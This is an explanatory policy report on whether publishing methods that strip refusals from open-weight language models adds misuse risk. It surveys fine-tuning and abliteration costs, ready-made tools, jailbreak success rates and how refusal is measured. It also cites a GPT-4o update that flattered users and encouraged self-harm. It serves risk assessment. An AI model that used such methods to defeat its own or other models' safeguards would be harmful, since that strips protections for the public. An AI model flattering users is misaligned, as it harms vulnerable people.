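# The marginal risk of publishing refusal-removal methods for open-weight language models

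## Open-weight models, refusal and the question of added risk

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers train most such models to decline requests that look harmful, such as requests for help building a weapon. This trained behaviour is called refusal. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone who has the weights can change them so that the model stops refusing, which this report calls refusal removal. Many methods for doing this are already public. The marginal risk of publishing another method is the expected harm that publication adds, compared with not publishing it.

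### Weights and who holds them

A model's weights are numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Training the model on many examples sets their values, as the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains in its 2024 report on open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models from scratch would cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing today's leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Changing weights that someone else has already trained takes far less money and skill. This difference accounts for much of the benefit of open weights (a hospital can adapt a model and run it without sending patient records to anyone)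 and also for the problem of refusal removal.

Most people use closed models, which they reach through a company's app, website or programming interface. The weights stay on the company's computers, and the user sends text and gets text back. Several arrangements fall between fully closed and fully open. AI that people loosely call "open source" is usually only open-weight, because the developer withholds the training data and training code.

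A company that keeps a model's weights private can put content filters around the model and enforce rules on who uses it and for what, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025). A developer can also ship filters with open weights, but the user can switch them off.

The developer also cannot take the weights back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which at the time of writing drew over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a large model-sharing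 site. Hugging Face could remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who has kept a copy could still upload it elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model but cannot make anyone switch to it.

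Developers also lose most of their ability to monitor use. By default, they cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, whether they run them on a laptop, on rented cloud machines or through a hosting service. Some monitoring is still possible because hosting services know which models they run, and very large models tend to need commercial data centres. The NTIA points out that this affects how well takedown requests work.

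This matters more as open-weight models improve. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026) reported a UK government institute's estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

### Refusal training and what it leaves in place

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of text, and the evidence that Casper and colleagues review suggests that it acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people, including which requests it refuses.

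The simplest way to train a model to refuse, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, is to collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model further on the pairs. The other common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) lists both as the usual ways to get a model to reject harmful requests while keeping it useful.

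Neither trains the model to recognise harm reliably. Xue and colleagues argue that models learn to associate refusal with linguistic cues in the training requests, including harmless ones, and then refuse innocent questions that share those cues. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Developers call this overrefusal, and it gives people with no bad purpose a reason to want a model without refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open-weight models. They found none with all the properties a developer would want, and they caution against treating current methods as a reliable defence.

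The more important limitation here is that refusal training does not remove the model's knowledge. Developers find it hard to remove what a model has learned in pretraining. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, therefore treats a model's capability separately from its disposition to share what it knows. In the report's account, capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and disposition determines how much of that capability a malicious user gets.

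Removing refusals can therefore expose only what the model already has. Further training can add knowledge, but that is a separate process and needs suitable data. A developer worried about a capability can try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data. OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and also trained the model to refuse certain unsafe requests. Filtering is attractive because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts it, nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

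A stripped model, meaning an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed, may answer every question and still be of little use to a criminal, because confident nonsense provides no uplift. Uplift is how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with the model than with the other means available, such as an ordinary web search.

### Refusal removal and jailbreaks

Refusal-removal methods fall into two broad families. The first is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples until it stops refusing. The second edits the weights directly, without further training, and is commonly called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Fine-tuning can even weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards.

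A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusal. It leaves the weights unchanged and works on both closed and open models. According to the second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass safeguards about half the time. But a closed model runs on systems the company controls, so the company may notice the jailbreak, block the wording and close the user's account. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface, which can override safeguards too, but the company can still withdraw the service.

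Users don't need jailbreak prompts once a model's refusals have been stripped out. The change is permanent and is copied with the file, so the division of labour among misusers matters. Tse and colleagues sort misusers into tiers, from ordinary users who never touch the weights up to actors with the resources of a model developer. They observe that the tiers interact, because one capable team can strip a model and re-release it, after which ordinary users need only download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

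Most people who want a stripped model therefore don't need a method. A new method affects them indirectly, when someone uses it to strip a model that nobody had stripped before or to make a better stripped version than those already available. It could matter directly to a smaller group of people who have enough skill to follow a published method but not enough to devise one.

### Marginal risk

Suppose a seventh hardware shop opens in a town where six already sell crowbars, and some burglars buy their crowbars there. The new shop's marginal risk is the number of their burglaries that would not have happened if it had never opened. That number is close to zero if the burglars would otherwise have bought crowbars from one of the other six shops. It is larger if the new shop is much cheaper, or if it stocks a tool for doors that a crowbar cannot open.

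Kapoor and colleagues brought this way of thinking into the debate about open models and built a six-step framework around it. They ask what risk open models add compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other baseline. The answer depends heavily on the baseline. For example, an open model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk.

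The same reasoning does not always lead to a reassuring conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues also looked at sexualised images of real people made without their consent. They concluded that open image models add considerable risk, even though photo-editing software had made such images possible for decades. Their reason was that anyone can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person and, once that version is available, people with no expertise can use it.

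The NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it goes beyond the risks from closed models, other technologies and already released weights. But it adds that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. Bengio and colleagues also warn that successive releases can together increase total risk substantially, even when each looks acceptable on its own.

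### Publishing a method and releasing weights

The work on marginal risk just described is about weight release, a developer's decision to make a model's weights downloadable. Publishing a refusal-removal method is a different decision, usually made by different people, and the argument would need changes to apply to it.

A developer who releases a model's weights makes its capabilities available and has to assume that somebody will remove its refusals. The natural comparison is with other models and other sources of the same help. A researcher who publishes a refusal-removal method adds no capability to any model but gives people a way to use capabilities in models that others have released. The natural comparison is then with the methods and models with refusals removed that are already in circulation. Someone can consistently think that a developer should not have released a model and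 that, now the weights are out, one more paper on removing its refusals does no further harm. But a release may also have been reasonable because the refusals were difficult to remove, in which case a method that makes removal easy undermines the grounds for the release.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company assessed the risk of releasing gpt-oss-120b. Before the release, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned the model to see whether an attacker could raise it to a high level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. It also tested other open models to find out whether the release would significantly advance what such models could do in biology. On most of these tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released the original weights and described the exercise publicly,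 but did not release the fine-tuned versions.

Researchers can choose which parts of their work to publish: the finding that a method works, a description of the method, the code, the test prompts, the model's outputs, or the altered weights. Each of these helps a different set of people. Altered weights are a special case because they give a model with refusal already removed to people who could not have applied the method themselves.

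Neither of the two decisions can be reversed. After publication, other people will have copied the paper and the code. A method might also work on models that developers have not yet released, so an estimate of the added risk based only on today's models could be too low.

If anyone with the weights can already remove a model's refusals, and versions without refusals are available to download, publishing another removal method may well change nothing in many cases. To know whether it does, somebody has to check whether older methods work as well on the same models and whether the people who would misuse the new method lacked one before.

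## Setting the comparison

Two people can agree on every fact about a refusal-removal method and still disagree about its marginal risk, because they compare its publication with different things or have different misusers in mind. Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework partly to expose such disagreements. They based it on threat modelling, a practice from computer security in which analysts write down who might attack a system, how they would do it and what defences are already in place.

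### The six steps, for weights and for methods

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their steps for weight releases. The right-hand column below adapts each one to the publication of a method.

| Step | For a weight release | For a refusal-removal method |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Name the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources | Do the same, and name the models on which the method works |
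| Existing risk | Estimate how much of this misuse happens without open models | Estimate how much happens with the open models, removal methods and stripped models already in circulation |
| Existing defences | List what limits the misuse now, such as spam filters or criminal law | Do the same, and check how well refusals hold against older methods |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Show what the release makes possible or easier | Show who would get a working stripped model because of the publication, and what harm would follow |
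| Ease of defending | Judge how defences could adapt | Judge whether developers can protect future models, and what protects people from the models already released |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | State what the estimate takes for granted | Do the same, including how soon someone else would find the method |

The threat step takes more work for a method than for a model, because removing refusals is not itself a harm. The same stripped model might write phishing emails for one person and advise another on poisons. Kapoor and colleagues criticize researchers for often lumping different cybersecurity threats together, and treat finding software vulnerabilities and writing malware as separate cases. Anyone assessing a removal method also has to specify particular threats, and may get a different answer for each.

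The analysis of existing defences applies less well to publishing a removal method than to releasing weights. When a developer releases weights, an assessor can assume that somebody will remove the refusals and can look at the defences outside the model. Email filters, for example, catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. When a researcher publishes a removal method, those outside defences stay the same, but the method targets refusal itself, so the assessor also has to find out how well refusal was working just before publication.

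Evidence about a method is also harder to collect than evidence about a released model, which an assessor can test directly. A method leads to harm only if someone uses it to remove a model's refusals and someone then does harm with the altered model. A paper may report how often the altered model stops refusing, but this figure does not measure how many people would use the method or what they would do afterwards.

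The fifth step fits this case least well. Kapoor and colleagues expect defences to adapt after a release, partly because defenders can use the open model too. Developers can use a published removal method to test future models, but this doesn't protect the copies already in circulation.

Kapoor and colleagues also list things that their framework leaves out. It does not compare the benefits of a release with its risks or include the downsides of withholding it, and it cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of. The same gaps remain when the framework is applied to a method.

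An older paper, Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), better fits the question of who gains from a publication. It covers the publication of AI research in general. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from other attackers, which they call counterfactual possession. They also ask whether the attacker could understand the research and use it. A publication adds little if the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway or cannot use it.

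### A formula for the added harm

These judgements combine in a simple way:

**added harm = sum over groups of actors of (number in the group) × (change in the share who obtain a working stripped model) × (chance that one of them then causes harm because of it) × (size of the harm)**

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent by modeling misuse as the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Applying this to a removal method requires a separate term for obtaining a model with its refusals removed, because the method does harm only by helping people obtain one.

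The *number in the group* is the number of people at a given skill level who want to commit the harm in question over a stated period, such as a year. It should not include everyone who downloads stripped models, since many of them only want to avoid overrefusal.

The *change in the share who obtain a working stripped model* is the share who get one if the method is published, minus the share who get one if it isn't. Someone who switches from an old method to the new one and ends up with an equally good model doesn't add to this change. A stripped model is "working" if it is good enough for the task the person has in mind. Refusal removal can damage a model's other abilities, so a new method may produce the first usable stripped version of a model even though broken versions were already online. The change may also be temporary. If another team would have found the same method six months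 later, publication brings the harm forward by six months.

The *chance that one of them then causes harm because of it* applies to people who would not have a stripped model without the publication. It excludes harm they would have caused anyway with a search engine or a closed model. If refusal was never what held these people back, this chance is close to zero, however many of them get the model.

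The *size of the harm* is the average damage when one of them succeeds, measured in a single unit. Murray and colleagues use US dollars for cyberattacks. Deaths and financial losses have to be added up separately or converted to the same unit at a stated rate.

The result is an absolute amount of harm, which is what a decision-maker needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a method that doubles access within a tiny group may matter less than one that raises it slightly within a large group.

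Because the terms multiply, if any term for a group is zero, the product is zero and the assessor can skip that group's other terms. A small term is not enough to dismiss the risk if the possible harm is very large, as with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

The formula won't give a precise answer. If each of the four terms could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product for one group could be wrong by a factor of 81. Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values of each term, then running many simulations across those ranges. They also argue that putting numbers on a risk makes it easier to see where people disagree, which is probably the formula's main use here. Two reviewers who disagree about a paper can find out whether they differ over how many people would gain access or over what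 those people would do with it.

The formula covers harm only. What defenders gain from the publication needs its own estimate.

### Three groups of actors

Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation, to grade cyber attackers from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. Three groups are enough to assess a refusal-removal method, and they differ in how they would obtain a model with its refusals removed.

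Experts, as the term is used here, could work out the method for themselves. Publication saves them some time but barely changes their access. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against resting the whole case for publication on this group, even though it includes the most dangerous actors, and ask researchers to look at all potential wrongdoers together. They add that many people who could rebuild a system from a research paper could never have had the idea behind it.

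Hobbyists can follow instructions for removing refusals but could not have written them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where publication makes the most difference. Publishing ready-made code extends the zone to people who could not have turned a description into a program. A new method changes hobbyists' access only slightly if older instructions already work on the models they want.

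The remaining group, probably the largest, can only download models that others have modified, so a new method reaches them through people who use it to remove refusals and upload the result. To estimate how much the method changes this group's access, an assessor has to ask whether an uploader would have removed refusals from the same model without it, and about as effectively.

The groups in the formula are therefore not independent, and an assessor who counts only the people likely to run the method will miss most of its possible effect.

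The marginal risk also depends on the model's size. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Someone with an ordinary laptop gains nothing directly from a model with its refusals removed if running it takes a rack of specialised chips, although a hosting service could run it for them.

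### Choosing the baseline

Medical researchers who report that a treatment helped have to say what the other patients received. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that AI researchers likewise specify the alternative, along with the system, the outcome and the population, rather than speak loosely of "uplift" studies. For a removal method, a claim in that form might state how much publishing it changes the chance that hobbyists obtain a working version of a particular model with refusals removed, compared with the methods already public.

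Five alternatives come up in arguments about refusal removal, and they bear on different parts of the formula.

For people who remove a model's refusals themselves, the natural comparison is with earlier methods. If an older method works as well on the same models and takes no more effort, the new one barely changes their access to models without refusals. If developers have hardened a model so that older methods fail on it, the first method that works could change that access a great deal.

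**Stripped models ready to download** are the natural comparison for everyone else. Thousands of them are already on Hugging Face, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*. This makes a large effect on downloaders less likely, but the number alone does not rule one out. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined a similar argument from AI companies, that they may relax their own safeguards once a rival has released an equally risky model. They find that total misuse would stay the same only if misusers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt that all these conditions hold.

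The same conditions apply to stripped models. A much-discussed paper might tell people for the first time that such models exist. Existing ones might be too old for the task or too large for a misuser's computer, and a newly stripped model might be good at something the others do badly.

**Base models** are models that have been pretrained but not yet trained to refuse. Some developers release them alongside the finished versions. A base model has few refusals to remove, but it tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, and it lacks any skills the developer added in post-training. An expert can train it further, but for a downloader without that expertise it is a poor substitute for a finished model with its refusals removed. The availability of base models therefore lowers the estimate of marginal risk mainly for experts, who hardly needed the new method anyway.

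Closed models matter to the comparison because a misuser can try to jailbreak one instead of removing refusals from an open one, and closed models are usually more capable. If a jailbroken closed model would give the same help, the modified open model adds less harm. Kapoor and colleagues advise assessors to check how well a closed model's safeguards work rather than assume that they do. The comparison is weaker for a misuser who needs to avoid the company's monitoring.

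*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests of biological and chemical risk typically compare a model's answers with what people can find online, and suggests that other available models may be a better comparison for judging a particular release. Comparing a model with web search is relevant to the chance of harm because it measures what the model adds, but it doesn't measure what the refusal-removal method adds. If a model with its refusals removed is no better than a search engine for some purpose, publishing another way to remove them is harmless for that purpose. If it is much better, most of the responsibility belongs to the weight release, and the method's share still depends on how many more people it enables to remove the refusals.

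An assessor needs more than one baseline. Comparing a new method with earlier methods, and with existing models whose refusals have already been removed, shows how much publication changes access to such models. Comparisons with closed models and web search help to show whether the added access leads to harm. For each group of users, the comparison should be with the best alternative they would actually use.

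A researcher who is fairly sure that another team will publish the same method next month can expect their own paper to add little harm. Shevlane and Dafoe nevertheless argue that researchers should leave this consideration out and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the same worry about companies, each of which might act recklessly because it expects the others to. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Someone predicting the effect of one paper should count the other team, but an editor or conference setting a rule for all such papers should not, because the rule would also apply to that team.

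### Common errors

One error is to compare the publication with a world without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. A pre-AI baseline is appropriate for estimating how much AI adds to cybercrime altogether, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, assumes no significant use of AI in its starting estimates for this purpose. But we can't attribute that total to a paper on refusal removal, since the models and the older methods would exist without it.

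The post-AI baseline also has a weakness. It rises with every release, so a series of small additions to risk can pass unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline as an open question. A moving baseline is hard to avoid when assessing a single refusal-removal method, because without models there would be no refusals to remove.

Another error is to treat "possible" as "easy". In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version, to show that a malicious actor could do the same and that holding the model back was futile. The students showed that people with their training could do it, but not that a typical scammer could or would take the trouble. People on the other side of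 the argument make the same mistake when they read that a skilled team has removed refusals from a very large model and conclude that anybody can. An estimate needs to include how much money, time and skill each group would need.

Today's baseline may also not hold for later models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* observes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model may bring unfamiliar ones. A removal method could keep working on such a model after older methods fail, and matter more there, or it could become useless if developers change how they train refusals. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again whenever the training data, the training methods or the model's ability to use tools changes materially. An estimate of a removal method's marginal risk needs similar updating,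 and should at least state its date and the models it covers.

Kapoor and colleagues' own cyber example shows how quickly a baseline can become outdated. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, and said they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used them this way. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By the end of 2025, Murray and colleagues had chosen cyberattacks for their first risk models, partly because AI was already raising the risk of such attacks. The 2024 judgement may have been right at the time, but it is no longer a safe baseline.

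### How much evidence there is

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies of phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of marginal risk. Because of these gaps, the studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the danger, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that the gaps do not make the studies wrong.

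Later work has adopted the concept of marginal risk faster than it has produced evidence about it. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models is an exception. Murray and colleagues rely on benchmark scores and expert judgement because there are too few reports of real incidents involving AI for statistical analysis.

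All of this work concerns models, so there is even less evidence to help someone decide whether to publish a method. Hardly anyone has looked for added risk, so the lack of evidence for it is only weak evidence that the risk is low. How many people would attempt misuse, and how likely they would be to succeed, will remain rough guesses for some time. The change in access is easier to study, because researchers can test the older methods and look for existing models whose refusals have been removed.

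## What a new method adds to earlier ones

Anyone judging a new refusal-removal method needs to know what people could already do and how much it cost. Published figures going back to 2023 show a clear trend, though they allow only a rough comparison because they come from different models and tests.

### What refusal removal has cost since 2023

Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it in 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned it on a single GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating training examples. The altered model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests, and its scores on two tests of general ability did not fall. The work required a set of harmful requests with compliant answers, which Lermen and colleagues kept private.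 *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites another 2023 study, by Yang and colleagues, that undid safety training with only about one hundred examples.

Abliteration still requires harmful requests, but it removed the need for answers to them. It grew out of a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which tested 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They estimated that their method would cost under $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

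Fine-tuning was becoming cheaper at the same time. In July 2024, Volkov reported in *Badllama 3* that standard fine-tuning removed refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. A newer technique took 30 minutes. Volkov estimates that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

Most later figures are for ready-made tools. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) compared four of them on sixteen models and reported times of roughly 2 to 45 minutes per model. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Financial Times journalists used a free tool to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested abliteration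 on models of up to 32 billion parameters and described it as needing one GPU and a few hundred prompts.

| Date | Source | Largest model | Money and computing time | Skill and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lermen and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | Under $200 on one GPU | Experience with fine-tuning; harmful requests with answers |
| 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | 72 billion | Under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model | Programming skill; harmful requests without answers |
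| July 2024 | Volkov | 70 billion | Under $2.50 and 45 minutes on one GPU | Experience with fine-tuning; harmful requests with answers |
| December 2025 | *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* | 14 billion | About 2 to 45 minutes | Ability to run a ready-made tool |
| May 2026 | The Irish Times | Llama 3.3, size not given | Under 10 minutes on ordinary hardware | Ability to run a ready-made tool |
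| November 2026 | Young | 32 billion | One GPU, no price given | Ability to run a ready-made tool; a few hundred prompts |

None of these sources gives a price for removing refusals from the largest models of 2026, which need far more computing power, but a start-up says it has done so with one of these models. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a commercial model that the start-up, called Abliteration, launched at the end of August. It says it built the model from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released with open weights about a month earlier.

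The prices cover only the final run, not the weeks spent finding a method or the attempts that failed. The eightyfold fall from $200 to $2.50 also looks bigger than it was for most people, because it saves less than $200 per model. Anyone with the skill to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023 could probably have afforded the $200.

The skill required has changed more. In 2023 a person needed experience with fine-tuning and a suitable set of examples to remove a model's safeguards, but by 2026 a journalist could do it with a free tool. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this used to take a more informed and persistent person, but "nowadays it's much easier for the average person".

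### The claim that a method "marginally lowers the bar"

In a short passage on ethics, Arditi and colleagues pointed out that people already knew fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, and acknowledged that their own method was simpler. They concluded that it "marginally lowers the bar" for altering open models but "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models". Almost anyone who publishes a removal method could make the same argument, so its premises are worth checking.

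The first of these phrases is about publication and the second is about weight release. Google told the Financial Times in 2026 that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models". If developers had already allowed for refusal removal, the paper did not change the case for or against releasing weights, no matter how many people later used the method. Publication could still have added harm, but how much depends on what "marginally" means, and Arditi and colleagues did not put a number on it.

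The added risk is small if these four things are true:

- Earlier methods worked about as well on the same models.
- The people who wanted a stripped model could already make one or get one.
- The paper did not lead to easier tools or more stripped copies than would have appeared anyway.
- The models could not help a misuser much.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Lermen and colleagues had reduced refusals to about 1% on a 70-billion-parameter model the year before Arditi and colleagues published their paper. Soon after that paper, Volkov reported a fine-tuning cost even lower than its $5 figure, so any price advantage abliteration had over fine-tuning did not last long.

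The second premise is true for experts but doubtful for others. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. A method that needs no training and no examples of harmful answers probably helped some people who had been unable or unwilling to fine-tune a model, though how many is unknown.

The third premise is the weakest. Young reports that fully automated tools for abliteration, which are based on the 2024 finding, are now public. Volkov notes that a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B with refusals removed was public 20 days after the model's release, and its maker had labelled it as abliterated. So at least one person chose the new method over fine-tuning almost as soon as it existed. Without it, that person might have fine-tuned the model, and the toolmakers might have automated fine-tuning. Other researchers were studying similar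 features of models around the same time, so someone else might have reached the same method within months.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the fourth premise might not hold for long. They thought the risk of misuse might be relatively low for the models of 2024 but could become significant in the near future. Their method was still public when better models arrived.

In 2024 the claim was a fair judgement about people who could already fine-tune a model. It was closer to a guess about hobbyists and people who can only download models that others have modified, and it looks too strong given the tools that followed. Nobody has shown how many of those people would have obtained a model with its refusals removed if the paper had not been published, so we can't say the claim was wrong.

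### What to measure

A reviewer can replace "marginally" with measurements of the new method and of the best earlier one:

- money per model, including data and failed attempts
- time, both the computer's and the person's
- the skill that someone needs to use the method without help
- the share of harmful requests that the model still refuses
- the capability that the model loses
- the range of models on which the method works
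- any defence that the method defeats and earlier methods do not

The comparison is fair only if researchers test both methods on the same models and put the same effort into each. If they spend weeks tuning their own method and run the older one once with its standard settings, the new one will probably look better than it is. Young gave each method the same prompts and nominally the same number of search trials. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran forty trials for each combination of method and model and kept the most harmful result that left the model's abilities largely intact.

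Skill is the hardest of these to measure, and the published comparisons mostly leave it out. Researchers could measure it in a small trial by giving one group of volunteers the older instructions and another group the new ones, then counting how many in each produced a working model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, so that they could check the answers afterwards. The volunteers could use such a model instead of a dangerous one, although those given the new, unpublished method would have to keep it confidential.

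On many models, earlier methods already leave few refusals and little lost capability, so a new method has little room to improve on them. Arditi and colleagues found that, after refusals were removed, scores on tests of general knowledge and maths moved by no more than 1.5 points in the largest model of each family. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. A new method that "preserves capabilities" adds almost nothing on models where an older one already does this well. But older tools do much worse on some models. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* reports changes in maths scores ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. A method that does less damage would add more on the models that older tools damage badly.

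A new method also adds a lot if it works on models where earlier ones fail. The developer of one recent removal method reported that older abliteration increasingly fails on new models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. After older-style abliteration, the share of refusals that remained in the newer release ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than in the older release. With the newer method, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Refusal removal had become harder on only some models, so an assessor has to check each model that matters rather than rely on a general trend.

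A new fine-tuning method that removes refusals from a model hardened against fine-tuning may not be the first method able to do so. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that defences of this kind remained vulnerable to simpler methods that involve no training. The assessor should therefore try the simple older methods on the model before concluding that the new one made removal possible.

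Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For every model, they found at least one method that made it far more willing to help with harmful requests while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge by at most 10%. Until a defence survives tests like these, a new method that defeats a new defence will usually add less than it seems to, because existing methods can probably defeat that defence too.

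### How the measurements can mislead

The quickest way to measure refusal is to search a model's answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the matches. Relying on this count alone means treating nonsense as a success, because it contains no apology, and missing refusals in unfamiliar words. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged these limits and used a second model to judge whether the answers were harmful. Volkov warns that a model with a high success score may be producing gibberish, since the usual score measures whether the model tried to answer, not how good the answer was.

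The error from counting refusal phrases varies. Young compared phrase counts with the verdicts of an automatic judge, a model that labels each answer as a refusal or not. Averaged across models, the phrase counts were not too low, but the two measures differed by a mean of 7 percentage points per model. Young also cites a practitioner's informal report in which phrase counting found 3 to 5 refusals in 100 answers and a judge found more than 33. If a new method appears to beat an old one by five points, the difference may therefore come from how refusals were counted.

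Automatic judges are more accurate than phrase counting, but they also make mistakes. Young cites a study that compared several counting methods against human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Phrase counting scored 0.37, Young's judge scored 0.61, and the best judges scored about 0.81. Nobody has checked Young's judge against human labels on models with their refusals removed, which may fail in ways that ordinary models do not.

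A model that stops refusing may still give bad answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tested 37 jailbreak prompts with a score that reflects both the model's willingness to answer and its ability, and usually got much lower results than the jailbreaks' inventors had reported. It argued that earlier scoring methods had mostly measured willingness. Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks which got past a model's refusal to do maths could reduce its accuracy by up to 92%. These results concern prompts, and changes to the weights may impair performance less. But Young cites a case in which altering a model raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

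Hossain and colleagues counted a removal as successful only if the model kept most of its general ability. Without that condition, some models scored as very harmful but probably could not have given much practical help. The formula for added harm counts people who obtain a *working* stripped model, and a refusal rate alone cannot show that a model works.

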